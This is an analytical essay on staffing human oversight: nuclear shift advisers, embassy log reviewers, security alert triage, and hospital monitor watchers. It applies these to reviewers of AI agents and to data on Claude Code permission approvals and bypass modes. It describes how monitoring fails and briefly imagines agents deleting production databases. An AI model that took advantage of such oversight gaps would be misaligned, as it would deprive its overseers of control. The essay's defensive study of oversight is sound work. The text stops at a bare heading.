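On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. More than two hours later, the supervisor of the next shift, who had just come in, became the first person to suspect the valve. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants to provide a shift technical advisor, an engineer to help the crew recognise and diagnose unusual conditions.

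The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) draws on the psychologist James Reason to explain why a crew may need someone else to spot its mistakes. An operator who turns the wrong switch can notice that she hasn't done what she meant to do. If she has misunderstood what is wrong with the reactor, she does what she meant to do and gets no such clue. In simulated emergencies, operators noticed none of their own mistaken diagnoses, and people new to the problem had to point them out. A developer who wrongly believes that an agent's command deletes only build files also gets no clue, because the command seems to do what she expected.

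In 1985, the NRC gave plants two ways to provide this expertise. A plant could put a dedicated adviser on every shift and involve him in normal activities. Or it could give the role to a licensed senior operator who already helped run the reactor and had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. The NRC preferred this dual role. A senior operator knew the plant thoroughly and trained with the crew, and the crew might be more willing to believe him.

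The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group that advises the NRC, supported combining the jobs in 1982 and again in a later letter to the NRC, where it noted that this moved away from an adviser independent of the operations staff. In August 1984, it returned to the question in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift*. In its reply, the NRC (1984) took the committee to be worried that a dual-role adviser would lose his independent, "diverse" perspective. The two sides disagreed about whether an adviser's knowledge of the plant mattered more than his distance from the crew's decisions.

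### Advisers who also helped run the reactor

By May 1991, 32 US reactors relied entirely on dual-role advisers and 79 used dedicated ones, according to a January 1992 staff review that NRC official James Partlow enclosed with his letter *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (1992).

The review found that dual-role advisers could struggle to independently assess the whole situation while helping to carry out emergency procedures. When a senior operator switched to advising, the crew might have barely enough people left to direct the response, read out the procedures and work the controls. Some plants also gave the adviser extra tasks in an emergency, such as notifying the authorities.

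In 1990, a relief valve stuck open at the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois. The supervisor who normally directed the control room became the adviser, and the shift engineer, a more senior colleague, took over from him. The shift engineer's office was out of sight of the control panels, so he may have known less about the state of the reactor than the supervisor did. He also had to direct the plant's emergency response. The new adviser spent much of his time on the phone notifying state and local authorities. Nobody corrected the shift engineer when he made a mistake about opening another set of valves.

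The crew had therefore lost the supervisor who knew most about the situation without gaining an independent adviser. Even if he had stayed off the phone, he might have been too involved in the earlier decisions to question them.

The NRC based its account of Dresden on visits to plants after 17 serious events between 1990 and 1992. Its teams usually spent one to three days interviewing operators and collecting records. They concluded that dual-role advisers had impaired crews' performance by overloading the other senior operators, and that the advisers sometimes lacked "fresh eyes". At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, where the adviser was the most senior operator on the shift, the crew did not anticipate how the reactor would cool as they shut it down. The investigators thought that someone without other duties or paperwork might have prevented the event.

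The investigators warned that their conclusions were essentially expert opinion and that they had not chosen the events at random. They estimated that the 17 events were between a quarter and a third of those that seriously challenged crews in that period. This is better coverage than a handful of famous accidents would give, but these conclusions are also limited because the investigators judged the events in hindsight and did not include uneventful shifts.

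### Dedicated advisers whom crews rarely saw

The dedicated advisers had different problems. At 20 of the 79 reactors that used them, they were on call and spent much of their time outside the control room. Some worked 24-hour on-call shifts and slept at the plant. They generally had to reach the control room within ten minutes of the start of an unusual event. At 15 reactors, the adviser's job left out reading the plant's logs, attending the shift handover, or both, so he could arrive in an emergency without knowing which equipment was out of service.

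At many plants, the advisers also trained separately from the crews they advised, and staff at several plants appeared to lack confidence in the advisers. The review didn't establish whether the separate training was the cause. Crews may also have had good reason to doubt some advisers, since a dedicated adviser didn't need an operator's licence.

The evidence from these events on dedicated advisers is mixed. At Crystal River in Florida in 1991, a failed valve caused the pressure in the reactor's cooling system to fall. An on-call adviser helped with the diagnosis, but a manager who was there to support the reactor's start-up suggested closing a second valve. Managers also noticed that an operator had bypassed an automatic safety system. At Diablo Canyon in California, the adviser was inexperienced and didn't normally work with that crew. He still told the shift supervisor that an alarming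 reading about the reactor's cooling was probably wrong, because the pumps were delivering water.

The crew at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska performed well in 1992 with a dedicated adviser, a separate person to notify the authorities, and senior operators who had divided up the remaining work. But they had also practised their emergency roles and had good procedures for this kind of failure, so we can't tell from the investigation how the crew would have done with a dual-role adviser.

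In several events, the most useful observation came from someone who had just walked in or was there for another reason. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 1979, an engineering supervisor entered the control room and noticed that something was wrong, 31 minutes after an operator had closed four valves instead of two. At Catawba in South Carolina, an engineer in the control room on unrelated business remembered an NRC notice about a similar problem and corrected the crew's mistaken idea. At Monticello, an operator returning from elsewhere in the plant suggested how to stop the reactor from cooling too much.

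These cases suggest that an adviser's distance from the crew's recent decisions may matter more than whether he has another job. An engineer who has approved an AI agent's steps for an hour may share its mistaken assumptions even if she has done nothing else. A colleague seeing the session for the first time might question them. But the cases exaggerate the benefit of distance, because nobody records the visitors who walk into a control room and notice nothing. An adviser who doesn't know what led up to a problem may also find it hard to solve, as the NRC's investigators pointed out.

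### Reporting lines and being believed

The adviser's position in the organisation also affected his independence. Some plants put advisers in a different chain of command from the operators. According to the NRC's review, this could make advisers more objective about operational problems, but it had to be balanced against the need for crews to accept their advice. Many companies had their advisers licensed as operators partly so that crews would listen to them.

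Credibility matters most when an overseer can only advise, because she has to persuade someone else to stop any harmful action she notices. A reviewer who reads AI agents' transcripts for a central safety team could have trouble persuading developers who have never met her. If she could pause an agent herself, she would depend less on their trust, but she would still need to understand their work to avoid pausing agents needlessly.

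An employer can make overseers more credible without combining oversight with another job. The NRC's staff wanted dedicated advisers to train in the simulator with their own crews, read the logs and attend handovers. An AI company could similarly have its reviewers attend a team's planning meetings, with someone outside the team appraising the reviewers' work. The reviewers would probably lose a little independence as they got to know the developers, but they would better understand what the agents were supposed to do.

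### The adviser who led the fire brigade

At Vermont Yankee, the adviser had a third possible role. If an emergency involved a fire, he was to lead the fire brigade instead of advising the control room. The company argued that this made the best use of his knowledge. After a year and a half of meetings and letters, the NRC's staff concluded in April 1992 that the two roles were incompatible, because a fire could cause the kind of reactor problem that the adviser was supposed to assess. But they took no further action while the NRC reviewed its policy on advisers at all plants.

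An event at another plant in the region had shown how quickly such double assignments could leave a crew short of people. Just before midnight on June 15, 1991, lightning struck the switchyard of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts. It started a fire, cut off outside power and the normal telephones, and shut down the reactor. Two of the five fire brigade members didn't go to the fire because they had to start an emergency pump. Once the plant was initially stable, the shift supervisor sent the technical adviser to the central alarm station to phone the plant manager. The crew notified Vermont and Massachusetts late.

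The danger in giving one person two roles is that a single event can require both at once. An engineer at an AI company, for example, might be on call both for system outages and for alerts about AI agents. If an agent deletes a production database, she has to restore the service and find out what else the agent has done. A record of average workload would not reveal this conflict, because on a quiet night the two roles may take up only a few minutes of her time. Her employer could look for such conflicts by listing the incidents in which she would be needed in both roles, as the NRC's staff did when they considered a fire at Vermont Yankee.

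### No new rules, and more flexibility for new reactors

The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* reports that the industry's trade body then surveyed plants about their staffing, and 110 of 113 replied. All of them said their staffing would be adequate for emergencies like the one at Yankee Rowe, and some had added staff or redistributed duties. But in a separate NRC survey, operators at some plants were worried about having enough people for complex events. Neither survey settles whether staffing was adequate, because managers had an interest in reporting that it was and operators had an interest in getting more colleagues.

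Researchers then visited seven plants and walked through accidents with the staff. The plants had not used a systematic method to set their staffing levels, although such methods existed. They often gave people emergency tasks that no regulation required. Most had more staff than the minimum, but they were also trying to cut costs.

By 1995, the NRC's staff thought they lacked sufficient grounds for new rules covering all plants. They decided to deal with problems plant by plant, and the NRC closed the issue in 1996 without adding requirements. This decision is only weak evidence that dual-role advisers were as good as dedicated ones, because the NRC had found fault with both arrangements and had never compared how often crews under each made serious mistakes in similar emergencies. Plants had also chosen their own arrangement, so a comparison of accident rates could have reflected differences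 in management, training or reactor design.

The NRC still allows the dual role and has become more flexible about it for new types of reactor. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (March 2026) replaces the traditional adviser with a requirement that engineering help be available to operators. A senior operator can provide this help, as can an engineer at another site who has the same or similar data. The NRC accepts a response time of up to ten minutes. One engineer can cover several plants if their designs are similar and the company has analysed her workload.

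The same guidance warns that a senior operator who takes on operating tasks may lose sight of "the big picture", and it tells the NRC's staff to check job descriptions for conflicts that affect safety. The NRC is less strict about the adviser because it expects the new reactors to need few or no urgent human actions in an emergency. This reasoning applies to AI agents only when they leave people enough time to respond. A reviewer who can respond within ten minutes is useful if the agent waits for her answer, but she can't stop a deletion that takes one second.

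### Unread logs at US embassies

At US embassies, information systems security officers with two jobs often left routine checks undone, whereas the worry in the control rooms was that an adviser with two jobs would be overloaded in a rare emergency. Each embassy has one of these officers to enforce the State Department's rules for protecting its computers and data. Only a few larger embassies have a full-time officer. Elsewhere, an IT specialist usually does the job as a collateral duty, the government's term for a responsibility added to someone's main job.

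The officers' duties include checking audit logs, which record activity on a computer system, for anything inappropriate or unusual. This is much like reading transcripts of what AI agents have already done, and both tasks are easy to put off.

The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined 51 embassy inspections in *Non-Performance of Information Systems Security Officer Duties by Overseas Personnel* (2017). In 17 of them (33%), inspectors had found that staff were not carrying out these duties, including regular reviews of logs, emails and hard drives. In nine reports, inspectors blamed competing priorities from the officer's other job. In others, they blamed poor training or supervisors who didn't hold the officers to account.

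The neglect may have had consequences. In 2016, the department's security bureau reported that testers posing as attackers had broken into staff email accounts, applications and operating systems. The bureau believed that security officers could have prevented this by monitoring the systems and reading the logs. But nobody had tested whether officers who read the logs would have recognised the attacks. In the experiment on silent defects in agents' code, participants did extra checks in nearly every task and still missed most defects.

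In October 2017, the department instructed embassies to give the officers enough time and resources for their security work. The OIG's *Continued Deficiencies in Performance of Information Systems Security Officer Responsibilities* (2020) then reviewed another 51 inspection reports, issued between October 2016 and September 2019, and found deficiencies in 25 of them (49%). Unread logs were again among the common failures.

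The figures show that the problem remained widespread, and the OIG reports that its inspectors kept finding it after the instruction. The evidence that the problem got worse is weak. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap of this size between two samples of 51 would still arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The second review also counted officers who had not made sure that their systems were properly configured, which may have raised the figure. Nor do the figures establish that the instruction failed, because the department had not yet sent it in the first year that the second review covers.

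### Who rated the officers

The OIG also surveyed all 516 officers and their alternates. Of the 176 who replied, more than 76% said they didn't have enough time for their security duties. Officers with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and the busiest officers less likely. Even if everyone who didn't reply had enough time, about 26% of the whole group would still have lacked it.

More than 70% said they weren't required to report on their security work to embassy management and the department's IT bureau, and they put other IT tasks first. The embassy's IT managers supervised the officers day to day and rated their performance, including on their other work. The IT and security bureaus in Washington defined the security duties but had no authority to make the officers perform them. The IT bureau had already complained in 2017 that it had little power to enforce improvements because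 the officers reported to local managers.

The OIG concluded that these reporting lines caused both the conflicting priorities and the lack of time. This fits the multitask incentive model, in which people shift their effort to the work their employer measures and rewards. An ambassador whose email is broken will complain to the IT specialist the same morning, but an unread log may never lead to a complaint.

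Reporting lines are plausibly one cause, but not the only one. The OIG describes the same arrangement as typical of embassies, yet about half of the inspection reports recorded no such deficiency. Some embassies may have had conscientious officers, helpful managers or fewer computers. Training was also a problem, since 54% of the officers who had recently taken the department's course said it hadn't prepared them sufficiently. The course concentrated on software that the IT bureau didn't supply and that embassies had to buy themselves if they wanted it.

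More than 82% of respondents supported full-time posts. They knew the work better than anyone in Washington, but many would also have been glad to give it to someone else. The OIG didn't compare embassies with and without full-time officers. That comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because full-time officers work at larger embassies, which probably have more IT staff to help.

The department could have run a better test by introducing full-time officers at randomly chosen embassies first. At some of the others, it could have kept the officers part-time but let the security bureau contribute to their ratings. If these part-time officers had improved as much as the full-time ones, the department would have learned that it could solve the problem without creating new posts. It would also have had to plant suspicious entries in the logs to measure catch rates.

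The department also had officers whose titles suggested that they supported colleagues across a whole region. One told the OIG that he didn't visit embassies to provide support, and another said that he was a regional security officer in title only. A dedicated reviewer at an AI company could also end up holding the role in title only if her manager keeps giving her other urgent work.

### Taking tasks away from the officers

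Part of the time problem came from the officers' official checklist, which the IT bureau had not substantially updated since 2014. The OIG found that of the checklist's 41 tasks, other embassy staff could do 13 and the IT bureau could do another 12 centrally with automation and other available technology, which would leave the officers with 16. The number of tasks is only a rough guide to the time saved, since reading a month of logs might take much longer than checking a printer's settings.

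The 13 tasks for other staff included reviewing security alerts and coordinating the response to them. Giving these to another IT specialist would help an overloaded officer, but the checking would still be a side duty for that specialist. The tasks for the IT bureau included searching for classified files on unclassified systems and reviewing users' activities and files for security violations. A central team could do these checks as its main job, using software for the first search. The team would know less about what was normal at each embassy, so it might still need a local officer to explain an odd file, much as a central reviewer of AI agents may need to ask the developer.

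The OIG recommended an updated checklist, better training, clearer roles for regional officers, and a yearly statement from each ambassador on whether the security duties had been done. It also asked the department to study whether full-time posts were feasible and to act on the results. The department accepted every recommendation except the one on regional officers, which the IT bureau said it had no authority to carry out. The bureau had issued an updated checklist by November 2020.

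The OIG's page for *Continued Deficiencies in Performance of Information Systems Security Officer Responsibilities* now lists all five recommendations as implemented, including the disputed one on full-time posts. The OIG had said it would close that recommendation once the department documented that it had completed the study and acted on the results. The department could have met that condition even if the study found full-time posts impractical. The list does not include the study's conclusion or any later count of embassies with unread logs, so it is not evidence that full-time officers or any of the other changes solved the problem.

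## Field studies of alert triage by security analysts and hospital staff

The embassy officers had to search the logs themselves. Many larger organisations use software to search, and people handle only the alerts it raises. AI companies do the same when they use monitor models to flag agents' transcripts for review. Hospitals also rely on alerts. Some employ people only to watch heart monitors, while others leave this to nurses who are also caring for patients, so the two arrangements can be compared, which is hard to do elsewhere.

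### How an alert reaches a decision

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had bought a few months earlier found the software and raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts this case and describes the steps that security teams follow.

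Detection tools compare network activity with rules that describe known attacks, and they raise an alert when something matches. A central system combines related alerts. An analyst then tries to find out what was running on the machine, whether the activity is still going on, and whether it is normal for that organisation. If she finds a harmless explanation, she dismisses the alert. Otherwise she investigates further, or escalates it to a senior colleague or to whoever runs the affected system. Some security teams are outside contractors who have authority only to notify their customer, not to block a connection. At Target, detection and escalation both worked, but the attack continued because nobody acted.

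### Nine true alerts among 109

Most alerts can be false even when the automated monitor raising them is good. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 events, ten of them harmful. If it flags 90% of the harmful events and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are true.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
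|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless events | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Flags every harmful event and 1% of harmless events | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Flags 90% of harmful and 0.1% of harmless events | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If a detector catches nine of ten harmful events and raises 100 false alarms, the reviewer has 109 alerts to check. Catching the tenth event would add only one alert, but cutting the false alarms to a tenth would leave her with 19. This is why Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, identified false alarms as the factor that limits the performance of intrusion detection systems when attacks are rare.

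The reviewer's mistakes add to the monitor's. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful events and the reviewer recognises 80% of those alerts as real, together they catch 72% of the events.

Security researchers often use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, rather than the share of harmless events that are flagged. For the first monitor, these are 92% and 1%. Anyone comparing two monitors has to check which one their makers report.

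### What full-time analysts find difficult

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (the teams that handle an organisation's security alerts) and interviewed 21 people at seven centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming. The figure of 99% false positives in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate, and other analysts gave different figures. One survey participant found an actual threat in one of every 100 alerts she investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

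Many of these alerts correctly matched a rule but were set off by legitimate activity. Interviewees called them benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert about a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks. Better software can remove some of these alerts, but handling them often requires someone who knows the customer's business.

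Full-time analysts didn't always know what had changed on the networks they monitored. At one centre, they investigated a surge of unusual traffic that even the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. A dedicated reviewer of AI agents would have the same problem whenever a team changed what its agents were supposed to do.

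Analysts who worked full time on alerts still had bad incentives. Those at outside contractors tended to escalate anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but managers helped choose the interviewees, and the study didn't measure how many attacks the analysts missed.

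### Whether false alarms cause missed attacks

Alert fatigue, which may also have affected the controllers at Reagan National, makes people respond to fewer alerts or respond more slowly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. Attackers can exploit the resulting gaps. But these habits alone don't prove that an analyst is fatigued, because someone with 500 alerts and time for 50 has to ignore most of them anyway.

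Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, varied only the share of alerts that were false. They recruited 52 people, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, to judge 50 alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. In one group 25 of the alerts were false, and in the other 43 were.

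| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for all alerts | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |

People with more false alarms took about 40% longer but didn't catch significantly fewer attacks. A smaller share of their escalations were correct, mostly because more of their alerts were false, though Layman and Roden present this as a loss of accuracy. If both groups had escalated 78% of the attacks and a quarter of the false alarms, they would have been equally good at telling the two apart, but about 76% of escalations would have been correct in the group with fewer false alarms and 34% in the group with more.

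The experiment doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. The average catch rate, unlike the median, was lower in the group with more false alarms (69% compared with 78%), and a study of this size could have missed a real difference. The participants also worked for less than an hour, so the experiment couldn't test whether months of false alarms wear people down. In an earlier experiment on fraudulent emails, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people caught a smaller share of them when only 1% of the emails were malicious, as the prevalence effect predicts.

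Experienced analysts also make mistakes with alerts from their own workplace. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre six real cases and asked whether each was a true or a false alarm, and why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or confident analysts didn't give better explanations.

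An analyst who dismissed every alert would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so the 83% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. At least four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan or an unstable wireless connection. The wrong explanations also matter, because an analyst who dismisses a harmless alert for the wrong reason may later dismiss a harmful one for the same reason. The study measured accuracy, not fatigue, and covered a single centre. It best supports the conclusion that making alert triage someone's full-time job doesn't ensure that they understand the alerts.

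### When security is an additional duty

Many organisations have no full-time security analysts. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists "Security as Additional Duty" among the ways to organise security work and gives small businesses, small colleges and local governments as examples. The guide doesn't report how well any of the arrangements detects attacks.

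Alahmadi et al. and Moosmann et al. recruited people who worked in security operations centres, so their results can't show whether a developer or administrator who triages alerts between other tasks does worse. Comparing a small college with a bank wouldn't show this either, because the bank has better tools, more alerts and more determined attackers as well as full-time analysts. A fairer test would give the same alerts to analysts and administrators within one organisation, and give some of the administrators time set aside for triage.

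### Nurses and dedicated monitor watchers

Hospital patients who need heart monitoring but not intensive care often wear a small transmitter that sends their heart signal to a bank of screens, a system called telemetry. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, describe different ways of staffing the screens. In some hospitals, nurses check them now and then and listen for alarms while caring for patients. In others, a nurse or technician with no patients to care for watches them. In one national survey, 61% of respondents worked in hospitals with such monitor watchers.

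Hoffman's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* summarises one of the main comparisons of monitoring with and without a dedicated watcher, a 1997 study by Marjorie Funk and colleagues. For nine months, a 26-bed heart unit at a university hospital assigned a nurse to watch the screens, check alarms and alert the patients' own nurses. For another nine months, the unit had no watcher, and each nurse was responsible for her own patients. The study compared 1,185 patients with a watcher and 1,198 without.

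One hospital study compared patient outcomes with and without someone watching the heart monitors. It found no significant difference in deaths, transfers to critical care or three of the five dangerous heart rhythms examined. With a watcher, there were fewer cases of sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm (73 compared with 99), but more cases of abnormally slow rhythms (101 compared with 60).

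Hoffman suggests that watchers prevented some of the fast rhythms by noticing early warning signs. The increase in slow rhythms might also be good news, because the researchers counted only those that led to treatment, and watchers who spot more of them will get more treated. But better detection should also have increased the number of treated fast rhythms, so we would need a different explanation for each result to count both as successes. The result for fast rhythms was also barely significant, and with seven outcomes there is up to a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

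The null results are no more conclusive. Only ten patients died in the 18 months, so the study could not have detected even a large effect on deaths. Changes in staff or treatment between the two periods could also have affected the results.

Funk, Fennie and colleagues (2021), in *Monitor-Watcher Use, Nurses’ Knowledge of Electrocardiographic Monitoring, and Arrhythmia Detection*, compared hospital units with and without monitor watchers. Units with watchers did not detect abnormal rhythms significantly more accurately. Nurses in those units did not know significantly less about heart monitoring, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skills by leaving the watching to someone else. However, hospitals had not assigned watchers at random and may have put them in units that had trouble detecting problems.

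Together, these studies give hospitals little reason to expect a large benefit from dedicated watchers. One possible reason is that telemetry software already sounds an alarm for most dangerous heart rhythms. A watcher adds less when alarms already alert the busy nurse, and the same may be true of a dedicated reviewer of AI agents when a good automated monitor already flags problems.

### Watching from another building

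Daniel Cantillon and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic studied a much larger system, in which technicians in a central unit monitored patients in several hospitals. They argued that activity at the nursing station might distract on-site staff, whose vigilance might also be "divided by other on-site duties" (Healio, 2016). Cardiovascular Business' *Standardized cardiac telemetry with off-site central monitoring helps outcomes* reports that in 13 months the unit received monitoring orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. It also reports that, among patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before staff called an emergency team, the technicians detected the change in 79%.

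That is one of the few catch rates for dedicated watchers in real work, and it means they missed about one patient in five. There is no comparable rate for nurses who monitor patients between other tasks. The hospitals also introduced standard rules about which patients needed monitoring. According to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016), they monitored fewer patients afterwards, and the number of cardiac arrests did not rise. This is reassuring about the technicians and rules together, but it doesn't show how much the technicians contributed, because the rules alone would have reduced the number of alarms.

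Dedicated watchers can be overloaded too. Sandau and Funk cite a randomised trial in which watchers took significantly longer to identify serious rhythms when they monitored more than 40 patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that at a US teaching hospital, an average of 66 patients produced an alert about every four minutes. Watchers often work 12-hour shifts, and Ruppel and Funk knew of no research on how alert they stay when they wrote *Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue* (2017). Watchers can spare nurses many irrelevant alarms, but in a national survey nurses complained that watchers also phoned them about alarms that were false or didn't matter. Watchers who can't see the patient may be unable to recognise such alarms.

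One case that Sandau and Funk discuss shows what can go wrong after a watcher notices a problem. A technician elsewhere in the hospital saw that a 78-year-old woman's heart was slowing and phoned her unit. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so someone put the technician on hold. He watched the heart slow further and stop, called again, and got no answer. He wondered whether the staff were already treating her or whether the reading was wrong. When the nurse came in for a routine check, she found the patient without a pulse, and the staff couldn't revive her.

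The hospital had a dedicated person monitoring, but someone with a competing job still had to respond. An AI company would have the same weakness if its reviewers could only message the developer whose agent was misbehaving. However, a reviewer can pause the agent while waiting for the developer to answer, an option the hospital lacked.

### Better alarms without more staff

In *Use of in situ simulation and human factors engineering*, Kobayashi, Parchuri and colleagues measured how well busy staff noticed alarms in an emergency department where nobody had the job of watching the central display. At random times, they connected a device to the monitor in an empty room, marked the room as occupied, and simulated a dangerous heart rhythm for three minutes. Staff responded to one of the first 20 simulations.

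Competing work was only one of several reasons. Two of the four computers that ran the system didn't start. Doctors and nurses consistently ignored the central displays, and people without medical roles sometimes muted the alarms without telling anyone. Over 17 months, the researchers repaired and moved equipment, put large screens at the nursing stations, changed the alarm settings and trained the staff. No one took on monitoring as a dedicated job. Staff responded to 11 of the next 20 tests.

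The rise from 5% to 55% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers changed too many things for us to tell which changes helped. Staff may also have learned to expect tests. Even so, the result shows that it would be misleading to blame every missed alert on a person's other duties. If a hospital had hired a watcher and repaired the displays in the same month, it might have credited the watcher with the whole improvement.

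Staff caught more emergencies with the improved system, even though false alarms remained very common. Over two weeks, 124 of its 127 fast-rhythm alarms outside the simulations were false. The system still missed nearly half of the simulated emergencies.

Some nurses would also resist handing over monitoring to someone else. In *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward*, nurses said they couldn't watch the dashboards continuously because they were often in other rooms. But most of those interviewed wanted to keep final responsibility for their patients' vital signs and examine the patients themselves before acting. A nurse dedicated to monitoring seemed most useful as support for new graduates.

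### A separate person during sedation

US guidelines from 2018 recommend that someone other than the person performing the procedure monitor a patient under moderate sedation. That person should know how to recognise breathing problems and have the authority to call for help. A moderately sedated patient is drowsy but still responds when spoken to, and she can stop breathing properly while the doctor is concentrating on the procedure.

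These guidelines rely on professional opinion because the experts found too little research to judge whether having a dedicated person monitor the patient reduces harm. In their surveys, anaesthesiologists, oral surgeons and dentist anaesthesiologists strongly agreed with the recommendation. This agreement is weak evidence of how large the benefit is, but the recommendation is still reasonable because a doctor can't easily stop halfway through a procedure to study a monitor, and a few minutes without oxygen can be fatal. Adding a second person for half an hour is a small expense in comparison.

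The guidelines let that person help with minor, interruptible tasks once the patient is stable, provided she keeps up the monitoring. This suggests that AI companies could let a reviewer with a quiet queue do light work that she can drop at once, but not build a feature with a deadline.

### What would remain after hiring dedicated staff

An overseer may miss a true alert because false alarms have made her dismissive, because she has too little time to open it, or because she is paying attention to another job. Studies of alert fatigue often do not separate these causes, although an employer would have to deal with each differently.

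Suppose the monitor from the earlier example raises 109 alerts a day, nine of them true, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about nine hours. A developer with one hour to spare can check 12, while a dedicated reviewer with seven hours can check 84. If both open alerts in random order and judge every one correctly, the developer will find about one true alert a day on average and the reviewer about seven.

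| | 109 alerts a day | 19 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with one hour | 1 | 6 |
| Dedicated reviewer with seven hours | 7 | 9 |

Hiring the reviewer raises the number from one to seven, while cutting false alarms by 90% instead raises it to six. In practice, a monitor with fewer false alarms usually misses more harmful events, unless its makers improve it or give it better information.

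Dedicated staff would still face all of the false alarms at first. They might reduce them over time, since analysts in security centres spend part of their work adjusting the detection rules, which a developer with one spare hour is unlikely to do. They would still be short of time if the company hired too few people, as a technician with more than 40 patients is. Hiring dedicated staff would remove only the competing job, and only as long as managers didn't give the reviewers other work.

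A company could estimate how much each cause of missed alerts matters by planting harmless test alerts and checking its records. If people missed more of them on days with a long queue, they would need more time or fewer alerts. If they missed more near a project deadline, although the queue was no longer than usual, their other job would be the likely cause. If they opened the test alerts on quiet days but still dismissed them, a dedicated reviewer might well do the same, so the company would have to improve the alerts or teach people to recognise the true ones.

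## Usage data and monitoring reports from deployed agents

Companies that sell or use AI agents already record how people respond to the agents in ordinary work. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they usually show only what the overseer did, not whether the agent's action was harmful.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate when most prompts deserve approval.

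Users who refused 3% of prompts could have caught every harmful one, unless more than 3% were harmful. If 10% were harmful, users would have caught at most 30% of them, even if every refusal was correct.

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in its earlier post on building auto mode, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agents may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

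Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse what they don't want. Anthropic takes the contrast with prompts as a sign that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible, since developers usually see a plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about what they want, and often see a prompt after they have moved on to something else.

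A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. The rejection rates for plans and prompts also cover different amounts of work, since a plan describes a whole task and a prompt only one step. If she refuses 3% of prompts at random, a task with 16 prompts has a 39% chance of at least one refusal. The gap between the two rates is therefore weaker evidence of careless approval than it first appears.

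### Prompts that never appear

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

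These figures are better evidence than the approval rate that people avoid checking, because users had to choose to turn the prompts off. That choice can be sensible when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in a sandbox.

Bypassed prompts also don't count towards the 97%. Suppose developers catch 60% of the harmful actions an agent asks them about, but a quarter of all harmful actions happen in sessions without prompts. They then catch 45% overall. An experiment that shows every participant every prompt wouldn't measure this difference.

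Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Auto mode's classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is useful. But when Anthropic tested an earlier version on its own employees' sessions, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so many of the blocks at Gusto could have been mistakes.

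### Serious harm in flagged sessions

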